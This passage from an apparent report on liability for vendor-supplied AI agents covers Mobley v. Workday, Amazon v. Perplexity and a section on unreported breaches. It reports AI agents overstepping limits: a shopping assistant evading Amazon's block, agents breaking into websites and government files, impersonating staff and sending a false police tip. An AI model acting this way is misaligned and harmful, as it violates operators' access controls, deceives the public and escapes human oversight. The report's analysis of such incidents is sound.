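Much of the work fell to the customers, who had to search their records, replace keys and inform their own clients. Cloudflare apologised to its clients and said it was responsible for the tools it chose. The insurer would be in the same position with its claimants if vendor B lost their files.

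### Mobley v. Workday

In the Irregular and Drift cases, security staff could eventually see that something had gone wrong, but Derek Mobley had only his rejections to go on. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, and claimed that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

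US employment discrimination laws bind employers and their "agents", which in this legal sense means anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, whether or not AI is involved. Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley's case to proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday the task of deciding which applicants to reject, which they would traditionally do themselves. Lin contrasted this with a tool that merely applies an employer's own criteria. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

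In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a preliminary collective action, so other applicants over 40 can join. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Two months later she extended the group to applicants scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched it on. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring this type of claim.

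None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. They also do not finally settle whether Workday was an agent, because the judge had to assume at that stage that Mobley's factual claims were true. Workday denies the claims and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions. A court would still have to determine how much of any bias came from Workday's software and how much from each employer's settings. If Workday lost, it and its customers would also dispute whether it could recover part of the damages from them. So far the parties have paid legal fees and gone through disclosure, and no court has ordered Workday to withdraw its product.

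The case shows how an outsider can bring a claim directly against a vendor. An applicant has no contract with Workday, so the liability cap in its customers' contracts doesn't limit what he can claim. A clause that calls the vendor an independent contractor is also unlikely to settle the matter, because the court looked at what the software did. The result might not apply to the insurer's system, because the ruling depends on employment statutes that explicitly mention agents. A claimant whom vendor A's orchestrator wrongly refused would need another legal basis.

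### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon did not buy this agent, but its terms restrict such agents. Amazon says it told Perplexity to stop in November 2024 and that Perplexity complied for a while. When the assistant later appeared on the site, it looked to Amazon like an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon added a technical barrier in August 2025, and says that within a day Perplexity released an update that got past it.

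An operator that has bought an agent can at least cancel the agent's credentials. Amazon had issued no credentials to Comet, which used those of Amazon's customers, so Amazon could not block the agent unless it had a persistent identity that Amazon could recognise.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity answered that the assistant in its Comet browser acts for the user and should have the user's permissions. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order told Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and to delete the data it had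 collected there.

Chesney gave Perplexity a week to appeal before the order took effect. The federal appeals court then paused the order while considering Perplexity's request to suspend it throughout the appeal, so Comet could keep shopping in the meantime. The main question remained open. By then, Amazon had paid its own staff to detect and block the assistant and had received no damages from Perplexity.

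Claimants also use assistant agents to upload documents to the insurer. If Chesney's reasoning is upheld, the insurer could refuse these agents even when claimants have authorised them, but it would first have to state clearly that they are not allowed and find a way to recognise them. It might do better to offer them a separate access point where they identify themselves, because claimants who rely on an assistant may otherwise be unable to file a claim.

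### Breaches that nobody reported

All these cases became public because somebody noticed a problem and had a reason to talk about it, so they are a poor guide to how often supplied agents break rules. Only Anthropic published a total to compare its cases with. Six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. These runs used an unreleased or less protected model in exercises that asked the agent to attack something, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often agents that check invoices break rules. It also leaves out any breach that the review missed.

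Some companies also decide not to publish incidents. Google confirmed its May incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to ETV Bharat, Google said it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

Outsiders revealed other breaches months later. Transluce, a research laboratory that studies AI systems, searched a web security service's public records for traces of agents. It found activity from as early as 6 March, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. The article also reports that an OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

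Researchers who find traces of an AI agent may be unable to tell whose agent left them. Transluce reported failed attempts on a Canadian government website from May and June but could not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The timeline also describes a Claude model that sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, and no one forwarded it to the police. Its source became known only because Anthropic disclosed the incident in October.

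Cases are also more likely to surface when the affected party monitors its own systems and is willing to publish. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents in tests involving another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. An organization without Epoch AI's expertise in AI, such as a garage or a small clinic, would probably not know what these requests were if it found them in its logs.

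Breaches that leave no trace outside the vendor are the least likely to be discovered. If a vendor secretly kept claimants' medical files, no website would receive a strange request and no registry would remove anything, so there might never be a case to report.
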